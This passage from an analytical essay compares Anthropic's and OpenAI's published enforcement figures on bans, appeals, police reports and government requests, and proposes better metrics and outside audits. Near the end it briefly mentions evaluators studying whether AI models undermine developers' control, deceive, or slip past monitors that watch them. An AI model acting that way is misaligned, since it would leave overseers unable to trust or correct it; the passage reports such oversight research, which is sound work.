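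The published totals are compatible with very different error rates. Suppose Anthropic wrongly banned 57,000 accounts, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and all the owners appealed, along with 341,000 people who deserved their bans. Or suppose it wrongly banned 570,000, or 5 per cent, but only one owner in ten appealed, along with the same 341,000 others. If reviewers reinstated 42,000 people each time, Anthropic would publish the same figures in both cases.

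Bans for fraud make these figures harder to interpret, because Anthropic counts accounts, not people, and one operation can lose thousands of accounts. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were throwaways whose owners never appeal. Of the other 1.4 million, about 28 per cent would have appealed and 3 per cent would have been reinstated, a much worse record than the overall rate of one in 270.

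Someone banned for her location because she signed up on holiday can often prove where she lives, so her successful appeal doesn't show that a classifier misread her conversations. A wave of location bans could explain the jump in successful appeals without any change in misuse monitoring. The jump could also come from a faulty classifier, a more generous appeals team or one large batch of mistakes. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures.

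Anthropic's stated grounds for bans have changed too. In its figures for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, as it had in its first set. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. It may have always counted those bans without saying so, or it may have started including them. Separate totals for harmful content, fraud and location would answer most of these questions and seem unlikely to help misusers.

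Counts of successful appeals also leave out mistakes that a provider corrects on its own. In the developer forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, someone replying to a banned user mentions a "mass suspension event" at OpenAI on 5 July 2026, which the company had reported as resolved. If OpenAI restored those accounts in bulk, few of them would appear in such a count. The Santa Clara Principles therefore include restorations made without an appeal among the figures companies should publish.

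### What OpenAI and others publish

OpenAI is the larger company but publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* covers government requests and child-safety reports but gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts, Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | No worldwide total |
| Appeals and overturned bans, Jan–June 2026 | 398,000 and 42,000 | No worldwide total |
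| Child-safety reports, Jan–June 2026 | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for data, July–Dec 2025 | 22 | 309 |
| Reports to the police about violence | No total | "Over 200" in July–Sept 2026 |
| Conversations read by staff | No total | No total |

OpenAI sent the US clearing house for child abuse reports more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous. OpenAI has many more users, it offers image tools, and a company that looks harder will find more. OpenAI also says it may send several reports about the same user or image, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

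Anthropic counted 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports" for the first half of 2026. Because the units differ, readers can't conclude that the number tripled. The three categories in the newer figure add up to only 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't account for the other 254 reports.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's most precise figures are on government requests. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, it handed over data in response to 62 of 75 demands for content, such as search warrants, and these covered 84 accounts. It handed over data for only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two demands for content in the same period and complied with both, affecting at most eight accounts.

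This is useful to the novelist in the courthouse example. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and police obtained chats from 84 accounts in six months by demanding them from OpenAI. But chats are now more likely to reach the police through reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI received 146 demands for content in the first half of 2026, an average of 73 a quarter. In the third quarter it made more than 200 reports to the police, nearly three times as many.

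Anthropic promises to tell users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many users it told. Both report national security demands in the wide ranges that US law requires. OpenAI reports 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reports 0 to 99 for all of 2024, after a year's delay.

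OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that police referrals disrupt violent plots. Rijo describes one of them, about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

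Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and he can't be among the 200. In any case, two examples wouldn't show how often the reports were justified. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many reports led to charges, how many the police dropped and how many got no reply. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular figures.

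Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports it makes to the police about violence, so outsiders have to count the ones covered in the press. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found two such reports in six weeks, one about a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. That count is a minimum, because reports that don't lead to an arrest rarely reach the newspapers.

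New penalties will make bans a poorer measure of enforcement, because a company could ban fewer people while ending the chats or pausing the accounts of many more. ChatGPT is getting the ability to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

The reports that both companies file under the DSA should fill some of these gaps, because the law requires them to include the accuracy of automated tools and the outcome of complaints. But the reports cover only the EU, and they differ in scope. OpenAI's includes ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. Anthropic says the EU's templates are "not always suitable" for such a service.

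OpenAI's counting rules would also surprise most readers. It records warnings as suspensions, and it counts removing an item and closing the account as two actions. For broad categories, it takes the median time for each subcategory and publishes the median of those medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory has. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 cases with a median of one hour, and two others have five cases each with a median of 200 hours. OpenAI would publish 200 hours, although the median across all the cases is about one hour. To its credit, OpenAI explains these rules in the cover letter.

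Google and Meta have published moderation figures for longer than either company, but mainly for their older services. Google gives totals for child abuse reports and government requests across its products, so Gemini users can't easily tell which part concerns them. Meta's enforcement reports cover Facebook and Instagram.

AI companies generally disclose little about what happens after they release a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Developers were especially secretive about how people use their models and with what effects. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

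### Figures that would help users more

The number of bans interests journalists more than it helps users. The novelist would learn more from these figures:

| Figure | What she learns | What a misuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations read by staff, per million | How likely it is that a stranger reads hers | That people read few chats, which he probably assumes |
| Share of flags that reviewers uphold | Whether a flag usually comes to nothing | Roughly how often reviewers clear people, but not why |
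| Median time to decide an appeal | How long she would be without her account | Nothing he can use |
| Number of delayed or withheld notices | How often silence means that the provider is hiding something | Almost nothing, if the number isn't tiny |

An enforcement figure can mislead users if a provider publishes it alone. For example, a provider could raise the share of flags that reviewers uphold by flagging only the most blatant cases, so it should also publish the number of flags. If a number is very small, the provider could publish a range instead.

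Response times need the most careful reading, because a median can leave out reports that never got a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test in which researchers, using the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland, reported 20 harmful answers to OpenAI. Two weeks later they had one reply, which had taken seven days and didn't identify the report it answered. The centre is a campaign group, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. Still, a company that calculated its median from answered reports alone would publish a figure of seven days, based on one report out of 20.

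OpenAI already publishes response times for users' requests for copies of their data. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 such requests in 2024, of which OpenAI refused 534, and an average response time of under 72 hours. Appeals would take longer, because software can answer most data requests while an appeal needs a person to think about it. But OpenAI can clearly count and time user requests.

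None of these figures is a true error rate. To estimate one, a provider would have to give a random sample of bans to reviewers who don't know the original reasoning. If they found 60 mistakes in 2,000 bans, the provider could publish an error rate of 3 per cent, give or take 0.8 points. This would cost little, and the sample would include bans that were never appealed.

Estimating how much misuse the monitoring misses is harder. Meta checks a random sample of what people view on Facebook to estimate how often they see content that breaks its rules. An AI provider that copied this would have to read random private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, and users might reasonably prefer that it not make the estimate.

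### Showing the details to an outside examiner

Some information, such as which signals produce the most false flags, would help misusers if a provider published it. An outside examiner could check that information in private and publish only the conclusions, as Britain's surveillance commissioner does.

Companies have had their moderation figures audited before. Meta paid the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement numbers for the end of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. The audit checked the counting but didn't establish whether Meta had been right to remove the posts.

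The DSA goes further by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the result, though they can cut passages that would reveal confidential information or weaken security. Large accounting firms chosen by the platforms did most of the first audits, which were published in late 2024. ChatGPT's first audit is probably at least a year away, because its extra duties under the DSA don't start until January 2027. That audit may not cover ordinary chats.

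AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work concerns the behaviour of AI models, not of users:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
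- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitors. These are systems that watch models for signs of misbehaviour, and they have nothing to do with flags on users' accounts.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
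- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out nearly everything that matters to a banned user. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the evaluators have less access than Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the arrangement fell short of the promise.

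Anthropic's arrangement is broader. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but couldn't veto them. That access might let them examine misuse monitoring, but METR's expertise is in testing models, which is a different skill from judging whether a reviewer misread a short story.

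The conditions Apollo negotiated with OpenAI would suit an examiner of misuse monitoring. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these omissions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An examiner on those terms could report, for example, that it checked 2,000 bans and found 60 were wrong, but that the company wouldn't show it its fraud cases. Readers would then know how far to trust the number.

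An examiner would also be another stranger reading private conversations. Providers could limit this intrusion by sampling from chats that their own staff have already read and by removing names. They should still tell users about the examiner's access in the general notice.
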